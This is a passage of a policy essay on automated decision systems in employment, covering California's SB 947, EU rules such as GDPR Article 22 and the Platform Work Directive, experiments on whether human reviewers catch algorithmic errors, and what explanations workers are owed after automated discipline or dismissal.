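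The Senate committee's analysis gives one detailed case, which it describes as "precisely what this bill is attempting to address". Ibrahim Diallo's entry pass stopped working, the company's systems locked him out one after another, and eventually guards escorted him from the building. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to discover that a previous manager, who had lost his own job, had never renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. Diallo got his job back but not the three weeks' pay, and he later left because colleagues had become distant.

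The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* blames a human omission and badly designed software, and argues that real AI might have prevented the firing. It is right about the cause, which is a problem for SB 947. The statute covers only systems derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. A program that cuts off access when a contract's end date passes probably isn't derived from any of these, so the law probably wouldn't cover the committee's own example.

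The final votes were 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory when Newsom signed the bill. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, McNerney's office had described it as the first such law in the United States.

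### SB 947 applied to Andon Market

SB 947 was not yet in force when Andon Labs dismissed its employee, but the case is a useful test of its wording. The lab clearly did not rely solely on Luna. It is harder to tell whether the lab relied primarily on Luna. The lab could point out that its own staff raised the question and that Luna first proposed only a warning. But the lab's blog post, quoted in The Star, refers to "Luna's decision to fire the employee". SB 947 would put the burden of proof on the employer, and an employer that has publicly credited its AI with the decision would struggle to prove that it relied mainly on something else.

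The lab would then have to show corroboration, and it would probably have passed, because it had the shift times, the purchases on the company card and its own earlier conversations with the employee. Luna's record of the lateness was incomplete, so a careful reviewer would have looked for another source, such as messages or camera footage.

But the reviewers also helped to produce the recommendation they were checking. Luna recommended going from a warning to dismissal only after the lab's staff prompted it, so when they approved the result they were partly agreeing with themselves. On the published record, they could corroborate the lateness, which did not depend on prompting, but their agreement was weak evidence that dismissal was the right response. The March and June versions of SB 947 required an independent investigation, and this review would have had trouble meeting that requirement.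 The signed version does not require the reviewer to be independent.

SB 947 also does not settle whether dismissal was too harsh. Most employment in California is at will, so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason is not an illegal one, such as discrimination. Without Luna, the lab could have dismissed the employee on a manager's hunch, and SB 947 would not have applied. An employee flagged by software will therefore have more procedural protection than one whose manager dislikes them.

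### The European rules

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as dismissal. An employer may not base such a decision solely on automated processing unless this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely safely on consent, because few employees can freely refuse them. Where the employer relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

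In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule by arguing that a decision was not "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score that predicted whether a woman would repay her debts, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain the score.

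Suppose an outside vendor scores a call centre's staff, and team leaders almost always follow the score. After SCHUFA, the score may well count as an automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. In California, the call centre could act on the score once somebody had corroborated it. The European rule is therefore stricter as written. Its effect is less clear when an employer runs its own software, because one company then both scores and decides, and the gap in legal protection that worried the court does not arise.

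In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how far humans had been involved when Uber closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their part had been much more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The ruling does not establish how much human review is enough, but it makes it risky for employers to rely on someone simply clicking to approve an automated decision.

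EU lawmakers may weaken Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, separately from the Digital Omnibus on AI, to allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even where a human could have made them. An employer could then argue more easily that automation was "necessary" when it was merely convenient. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already loosened its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits solely automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps a tighter restriction for sensitive data such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so British employers, like those in the EU, cannot avoid the rules by having someone click to approve a decision without considering it.

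The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. It makes no exception for consent and applies regardless of how heavily the platform relied on software. It also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and to protect them from dismissal for doing so. That protection is valuable because reviewers who fear trouble for overriding the system have a reason to approve its decisions.

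Requiring a human decision is difficult when a platform needs to act quickly. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver has assaulted her, the platform will want to suspend the driver immediately, and under Article 10 it must have someone on duty to do so. A large platform can afford this, and suspension on an accusation alone is the kind of decision that most needs a person's attention. A small delivery app with a few dozen couriers will find it more of a burden.

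### What a human decision adds

One argument for requiring a human is that people can consider context that software misses. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate drivers' safety. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them, and some wrongly lost a bonus. Anyone who watched the footage would have seen the mistake. But a human who doesn't watch it can't correct the mistake, so this argument supports a duty to examine evidence more than a rule that a human must sign off on the decision. The argument is also stronger against scoring tools than against agents, because a capable agent could review the footage too, or ask the driver what happened.

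The argument that humans should decide because they are more merciful is less convincing. Luna was far more forgiving than most managers, and at Andon Market people pushed for the harsher outcome. Human managers are also likely to show more mercy to employees they like. A better version of the argument is that a harsh model may affect every branch of a company at once, rather than just one team as a harsh manager would. Having separate people decide limits that damage, but only if they are willing to depart from the model's recommendation.

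Diallo's case supports the argument from accountability. His employer was legally responsible throughout, but this did not help him during the three weeks when nobody could explain or reverse the decision. A named person who made the decision can at least give reasons and reconsider, but that person also needs the power to undo what the system has done, which Diallo's manager lacked. A manager who is given responsibility without that power only takes the blame for decisions they cannot change.

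The argument from dignity would hold even if software made better decisions. People who lose a job can also lose their home or their standing among colleagues, and many people feel that only someone who could understand such a loss should impose it. In Lee's experiment, people thought algorithms were less fair than humans at evaluating workers, which suggests that the feeling is common. Dignity is a reason for a person to hear the employee's side before the decision as well as to deliver the news. A manager who signs a letter without reading it does not respect the employee's dignity, and such a letter may be worse than an openly automated one because it gives the false impression that somebody thought about the case.

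### The case against requiring one

The most serious objection of principle to requiring a human decision is that human managers are inconsistent and often biased, so giving them the last word may protect their prejudices. A system can apply the same lateness rule to the manager's friend and to an employee the manager dislikes. But software can learn human bias too. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Amazon abandoned a hiring tool because it had learned from ten years of mostly male applicants to exclude women. AI agents aren't reliably consistent either, since different models gave opposite recommendations on the same Andon Market file.

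Software can also repeat one error across many employers. *From Hire to Fire*, an article from the University of Miami's business law review, discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit by a man over 40 who applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and the court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action. The case concerns hiring, and his allegations have not been proven. But if he is right, one faulty tool had the same effect as a hundred prejudiced managers acting separately. Managers can be biased too, and the sensible response is probably to have software check their decisions, for example by showing that a manager warns some employees for lateness and excuses others.

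Cost is a weaker objection to requiring human review of dismissals. If a firm of 1,000 people issues 150 warnings and dismissals a year that rest mainly on a system's output, and a manager needs two hours to corroborate each one, the work takes 300 hours a year, or about 15% of one full-time job. Most firms can afford that, and avoiding mistaken dismissals would recover some of the cost. The objection is stronger against rules that cover every shift change or task assignment, and for platforms that suspend very large numbers of accounts. But with that many suspensions, even a small error rate harms many people.

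The hardest objection to answer is that human review becomes a formality. A manager with forty flagged employees and an hour to spare will approve nearly all of the system's recommendations, and the firm can then tell a court that a human decided. This objection is strong against a rule that only bans relying solely on the system, and almost as strong against one that requires a human decision but doesn't specify what the person must do. It is weaker against a duty to corroborate the system's output, provided the evidence comes from somewhere else. SB 947 would be harder to satisfy with a cursory review if it required the reviewer to cite at least one relevant fact from outside the system's data, such as the employee's explanation or a test of the headset.

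## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers often miss a system's mistakes, and they also overturn some of its correct recommendations. In most experiments on decisions about people, the reviewers saw only the information the system had used, as a team leader does when checking a call centre worker's score against the log behind it. Review worked better in a study where reviewers could look for more information themselves.

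### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission), as when a manager warns a punctual employee because of a faulty clock-in record. It can also lead them to miss a problem the system did not flag (an error of omission), as when a manager ignores a complaint of bullying because the bully's rating is high.

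Reviewers leave some mistakes uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A manager may be able to approve a dismissal with one click, but overruling it may require a written explanation and an awkward call to head office. Overruling is also riskier for her. If she keeps an employee who later steals from the till, her colleagues will remember that she kept him, whereas if she approves a mistaken dismissal, she can blame the software.

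Trust also grows with each correct output. If a system is right 19 times in 20, someone who checks every case will rarely find a mistake and will probably start checking less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved, with the more experienced recruiters accounting for most of the effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may require a worse AI. The result suggests that as systems improve, people may become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

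Time pressure may also cause reviewers to miss mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. In Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item, the algorithmic fairness researcher Ben Green notes that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Extra time also does little to help a reviewer who lacks information.

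### Experiments on hiring and discipline

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had a CV written for a different job. Participants had four minutes per vacancy, and in most rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI.

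Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only candidates of one group for a well-paid job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, their choices closely matched its recommendations. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor. The participants were members of the public, but those with hiring experience did no better.

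Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was wrong, and someone who reviewed one vacancy had no way to see the bias. It would have been easy to see by comparing results across hundreds of vacancies. Even careful human review of individual cases is therefore a poor way to detect discrimination.

Discipline has been studied less. In *Fired by an algorithm?*, Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) gave five cases of misconduct to 76 final-year students of human resources. Of these, 45 saw deliberately strict recommendations from a supposed AI, and 31 decided alone. The students who saw recommendations chose harsher penalties in every case and finished the set faster, in 104 seconds on average compared with 133. One case concerned an employee who was 20 minutes late for the second time in three months. Human resources experts thought a verbal warning was enough, but the supposed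 AI proposed suspension. On a scale from 0 for no action to 4 for dismissal, the average penalty was 1.55 among students who saw the recommendation and 0.98 among those who decided alone.

Strict advice sometimes moved students away from the experts' judgment, but in a case of confirmed theft it moved them closer. In another case, about an unproven accusation of sexual harassment, the experts favoured suspension and the supposed AI recommended dismissal. Most students who decided alone would have done nothing. Those who saw the advice gave an average penalty almost identical to the experts', even though at least half of them chose dismissal.

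*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found a different pattern. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each picked one person from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, and earned more if that person had done well at a real task or repaid real money. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

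Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was large, and they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias.

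These findings differ because the participants faced different choices. The American participants had no reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so they followed the recommendation. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, and had their own views about which of these mattered. In both experiments, people were poor at telling good advice from bad. A reviewer who accepts 55% of all recommendations, whether right or wrong, is no better at telling them apart than one who accepts 90%.

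Managers may also accept or reject a system's ratings for reasons unrelated to accuracy. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. About 60% used an algorithm's rating of an employee when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low, mostly because they worried about their relationship with the employee. Letting them adjust the final score made no difference. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised the share who used a low rating to 63%, apparently because they then felt they understood the algorithm. The employee was invented, so the experiment cannot establish whether the low ratings were accurate, and therefore whether using them more often was an improvement.

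### A study in which review helped

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, contact suitable candidates for each vacancy. Since 2023 its software has recommended 100 candidates to them, a list they can consult or skip before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

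| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters using the list, then searching | 0.854 |

Recruiters closed about a third of the AI's gap from parity when they reviewed its list, and about half when they then also searched for candidates. They had advantages that participants in the experiments lacked. They could find candidates the system had not suggested, they were responsible for the final selection, and Jobindex recorded how candidates responded. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

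The study was not randomised. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the result. One author works at Jobindex. The company also doesn't know which candidates employers eventually hired. The results are still the best evidence here that people can reduce a system's bias in real work, at least when they do more than approve its output.

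Letting managers overrule a system can also make results worse. Carrier Management (2015) reports on research that covered 15 companies and more than 300,000 hires for jobs such as data entry and call centre work. An algorithm scored applicants' answers to a test, and managers could hire against its advice. According to Quartz, the managers who did so got worse results, mainly because the people they chose left sooner. People who stay longer don't necessarily work better, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every override corrects a mistake.

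### An illustration with 1,000 dismissals

In a hypothetical example, a system recommends 1,000 dismissals, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who investigates each case independently catches 40 of the 50 errors but also wrongly overturns 38 of the 950 correct recommendations. A reviewer who mostly defers to the system catches five errors and wrongly overturns two correct recommendations.

| | No review | Mostly defers | Investigates |
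|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dismissals that go ahead | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| Share of recommendations overturned | 0% | 0.7% | 7.8% |

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so a firm that counted only the total would wrongly conclude that careful review was worthless. The firm can still dismiss an employee it wrongly kept if the problem continues, but someone wrongly dismissed loses their income at once and may never get the job back. The balance could be different when a care worker is accused of hurting patients, and the employer might need to suspend them on full pay while it investigates.

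Careful review also takes longer. At two hours per case, it would take 2,000 hours, while a deferential reviewer who spends three minutes per case would need 50. The firm would spend about 56 extra hours, more than a week of a manager's time, for each additional wrongful dismissal it prevented. But losing a job can easily cost an employee months of wages.

### Can review make a bad system look acceptable?

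Green thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that its algorithm is fit for use. The agency can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

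A newer experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), lends this some support. It asked people to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement made them about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system when the error rate was 10%, and about 24 points more likely when it was 30%. Job seekers may reasonably want a person involved for dignity's sake, whatever the error rate. But this also means that an employer can make a system more popular by adding a reviewer who doesn't catch any errors.

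Defenders of human review reply that badly designed review does not discredit all review. Most of the failures came from arrangements in which nobody could have done well, and Jobindex's recruiters did better when they had more to work with. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework that starts from the task, its risks and how the system works. One of its examples is software trained on 1,000 earlier applicants to score recorded job interviews. The main risk is that the software underrates some people, so a sensible reviewer would watch the interviews of low-scoring applicants instead of glancing at the whole ranking.

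This reply is right about review, but it does not justify laws that only require a reviewer to exist. Green also wants to keep oversight. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the plan. Private employers have no equivalent public approval process, but they could still test their reviewers before relying on them.

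### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system, which Diallo's manager lacked, and protection from any penalty for doing so, because authority is not enough if people are afraid to use it. In follow-up interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An employer that wants honest review therefore has to tell managers that overruling the system is part of their job, and must not mark them down for doing it often.

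Evidence from outside the system probably matters most, although SB 947's duty to corroborate does not require it. When the reviewer sees the system's recommendation also matters. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which people relied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, although they liked this design less. A manager could read the employee's file and write down a provisional decision before opening the recommendation.

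The time a reviewer needs depends on what there is to check. Four minutes might be enough to compare two timesheets, but not to interview a witness. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants picked the unqualified fifth candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%, although the AI never recommended that candidate. The researchers excluded these trials, so their main results come from trials in which participants were paying more attention.

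Of these needs, training has the weakest evidence. In the same experiment, participants who first took a test of unconscious bias were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. However, the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Practice on old cases with known outcomes is probably more useful than general warnings about bias. The professionals in the European study asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both. Reviewers also need to maintain their ability to judge cases without the AI.

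### How to test a reviewer

The overturn rate is the easiest thing to measure and to misread. A rate of 0.7% could mean that the reviewer defers to everything or that the system is almost always right. A legal minimum rate would be a mistake, because managers could meet it by overturning cases at random. The rate is more useful when an employer breaks it down by manager and by type of employee, which could show, for example, that one manager overturns warnings only for friends. The employer should also compare final outcomes by sex, race and age, since reviewers of single cases cannot see such patterns.

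Seeded errors are a better test. The employer adds invented cases with known mistakes to the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. With 20 cases, the careful reviewer in the illustration would catch about 16 and the deferential one about two, a difference too large to be luck. The mistakes must resemble real ones. A reviewer can catch an obvious arithmetic error in the score without looking beyond the system's data, so some cases should contain a plausible log that another record contradicts. Others should contain correct recommendations that look doubtful, to identify reviewers who overturn too much. The employer must also ensure that no seeded case leads to a real dismissal.

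Very short review times can show that a review was inadequate. The students who saw an AI's advice on discipline spent about 21 seconds on each case, and a firm whose managers approved real dismissals that quickly would have trouble defending them. Long review times are less informative, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An inspector would learn more from a record of which other documents the reviewer opened and whom they spoke to. The inspector could also give a second reviewer a sample of the files without the AI's recommendations and compare the decisions.

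Employers would have to repeat these tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. Reviewers' behaviour in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave a year later, and a more capable model could change it again.

### What the EU AI Act requires

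The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the employer that uses it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start to apply to employment systems in December 2027. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) examines this oversight framework in relation to fairness.

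The Act therefore covers authority and training directly. It does not explicitly require that reviewers have enough time or evidence from outside the system. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, these two articles do not protect reviewers from punishment for overruling the system. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, given that people followed recommendations they considered poor. Employers must monitor how the system operates, but neither article requires them to measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch.

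An employer could appoint a trained manager with full power to override the system, allow two minutes per file, and argue that it had complied. An inspector's best answer would be that "support" includes the time and information needed to do the job. Results from tests with deliberately planted errors would be the most persuasive evidence that the manager had neither.

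## What explanation is a worker owed?

Workers often have the evidence a reviewer most needs, such as a photo of a parcel on a doorstep or a text to a manager about a late bus. They can offer it only if they know what the employer thinks they did. European, Californian and international rules all entitle workers to some kind of explanation, but "explanation" can mean four different things.

### Four things called an explanation

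*Notice* means telling a worker that an automated system played a part in a decision. A call centre employee who gets notice knows to ask for a person or check whether colleagues got the same letter, but the notice contains nothing about her own case that she could dispute.

Her *data* are the records the system held on her, such as the log of her calls. With a copy, she can point out that the log counted an afternoon with a broken headset as idle time. She can't tell from the log alone whether that mistake affected the outcome.

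The *general logic* is the set of rules the system applies to everybody. For example, it might count idle minutes, transferred calls and customer ratings, and give idle minutes the most weight. A worker who knows this can change how she works, or object to toilet breaks being counted as idle time.

The *reasons for the decision* explain how all this applied to her. She got the warning because the log shows 94 idle minutes on 3 March, and without them her score would have been high enough to avoid it. This explanation is more useful to her than forty pages on how the scoring model works, because she can now argue that the record is wrong, that the rule doesn't fit her case or that the penalty is too harsh.

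### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed for years about what this meant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it covered only the general logic, which a company could describe before making any decision. Others replied that nobody can contest a decision without knowing its grounds, as Metikoš recounts in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023).

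*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, largely settled the argument in favour of explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information showing that her credit was very good.

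The Court held that she was entitled to a short, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and a complicated system doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual, which is a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

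An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had proposed that the company disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require that much disclosure. A worker who suspects that the stated reason is not the real one may therefore need a court or regulator to find out.

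Companies often reply that the details are trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where disclosure would compromise such a secret, but the Court ruled that EU law forbids this blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise because the company no longer judges its own claim, but it is slow, which is a serious drawback for a courier who has no income in the meantime.

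### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already applied Article 15(1)(h) to work in April 2023, in three judgments against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The decisions it treated as automated included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, estimating the probability of fraud and deactivating drivers, according to a TechCrunch report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. As Metikoš explains, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had used and the general weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. It rejected the trade secrets defence because the companies could have disclosed part of the information.

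Four of the drivers had lost their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's messages to three of them gave no details of what they had supposedly done. Uber interviewed the fourth driver before describing the alleged conduct. The court ruled against Uber on the first three and in its favour on the fourth. Interviewing the three drivers and explaining the allegations in a few specific sentences would probably have cost Uber much less than the litigation.

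The court also limited the right to decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš thinks the wording allows a broader reading, which Austria's regulator adopted in 2020, and points out that an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. The narrow reading is grammatically defensible, but it creates a loophole. A firm doesn't have to explain its algorithm if it persuades a court that its managers really took part in the decision, however heavily they relied on the algorithm. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this loophole when an outside company supplies the score.

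The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had told two of them only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as little more than symbolic. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, ADCU, reports a penalty of €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 covers 146 days. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model". The union is not neutral, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, confirms the penalty.

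In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Uber's system could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The authority's spokesman said drivers could not challenge these decisions because they had learned too little about the reasons for them (Newman, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, 2026). Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human review and opportunities to dispute decisions (*Netherlands*, 2026).

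According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The drivers have waited six years for a decision that is not yet final, and a fine does not compensate them.

### What the newer laws add

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't. It applies when an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a manager made the decision. If the decision significantly affects a worker, and the worker believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers before they start using such a system. Because the rules on high-risk employment systems don't start until December 2027, workers probably can't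 rely on Article 86 before then.

The European Parliament and Council went further in the Platform Work Directive. Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers, by their first working day, the main parameters of its systems, how important each one is, and its grounds for suspending accounts. Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of any decision "taken or supported" by a system and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority and training for the job. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker hasn't asked for them. Courts can order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it.

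Article 11 does not cover anyone who is a "business user" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. This may exclude some self-employed drivers, who would have to rely instead on the earlier regulation's duty to give reasons.

Article 15(1)(a) of the ILO's Convention No. 193 entitles platform workers, on request, to a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work, but it does not specify what the explanation must contain. Article 24(4) also requires countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A country could do this by letting a judge examine the material, as in the EU, or by letting platforms withhold whatever they call sensitive. The convention does not clearly rule out the second approach, which would leave workers with very little explanation.

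Under California's SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system when deciding to discipline or dismiss someone must provide a post-use notice with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, whom the employee can contact, and that retaliation is illegal, but it does not have to include any reasons for the decision.

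The employee can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, would have entitled her to a copy of the last 12 months of data instead. She could have checked a copy line by line, but the employer writes the description and chooses what to emphasise.

| Law | Notice | Worker's own data | General logic | Reasons for the decision |
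|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | If solely automated | Copy, on request | If solely automated | If solely automated, on request |
| AI Act | Before use | No separate right | The system's role | Main elements, on request |
| Platform Work Directive | By first working day | Copy, under the GDPR | Main parameters and their importance | In writing; automatic for suspensions |
| Convention No. 193 | Before engagement | Access, on request | Only the effect on work | In writing, on request |
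| SB 947 | With the decision | Description, on request | No | No |

### A courier suspended for suspected fraud

Suppose a delivery company's system adds up points for suspicious activity. A courier gets 15 points for each delivery confirmed on her phone more than 300 metres from the customer's address, 10 for each refund claim over a missing order, and 5 for a new phone. The system flags anyone with 60 points or more. One courier has three deliveries confirmed too far from the address, two refund claims and a new phone, totalling 70 points, and the company suspends her. Assume she is an employee, because SB 947 would not protect her otherwise.

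A useless notice might read:

> We have suspended your account because our systems detected activity that breaches our terms. This decision is final.

This notice would satisfy SB 947:

> We have suspended your account. We relied primarily on an automated decision system to make this decision. A human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. You can contact Dana Ruiz at the number below for more information, or to request a description of your own data that the system used. The law prohibits us from retaliating against you for using your rights.

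The courier now has a name and a number, but she still doesn't know which deliveries the company means. If she requests a description, the company may give her the dates and distances, or only "location records and refund claims from March". She could argue that the second answer is not "meaningful", but she would still be suspended while she argued about the description.

A better notice uses reason codes, which are standard labels for the factors that counted against someone, and adds a counterfactual:

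> We suspended your account on 14 March for suspected false deliveries, under rule 6 of the courier handbook. Your phone confirmed three deliveries away from the address: order 4417 (410 metres away), order 4502 (350 metres) and order 4533 (620 metres). Customers claimed refunds for orders 4417 and 4533, which they reported missing. A new phone was also registered to your account on 5 March. The system would not have flagged you if your phone had confirmed any one of these deliveries at the address, but it would still have flagged you with one fewer refund claim. Dana Ruiz reviewed these records and made the decision. You can send her any photos, messages or other evidence you have.

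The courier can answer this. Order 4502 went to a hospital whose reception is 350 metres from its postal address, and she still has the customer's message asking her to leave it there. Without that delivery her score falls to 55. She can also point out that the new phone, which the system counted against her, may have recorded the other two locations wrongly. She and the reviewer would then be discussing what happened, though this wouldn't prove her innocent and the reviewer could still ask about the missing orders.

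The company may worry that fraudsters will learn to avoid its checks, as Uber argued in Amsterdam. That is a good reason to keep the points and the 300-metre limit secret, and the notice leaves both out. But it doesn't justify hiding the order numbers, because a courier who faked a delivery already knows where she was. The notice would also take little extra work, since SB 947 already requires a reviewer to corroborate the decision.

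### When the system cannot explain itself

The company can write this counterfactual because it can change one record and run its scoring model again. More complicated models are harder to summarise. They may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one can depend on the others, so different methods can give different answers about which factor mattered most. But an inspector with access to the model can still check whether changing a particular record would have changed the result.

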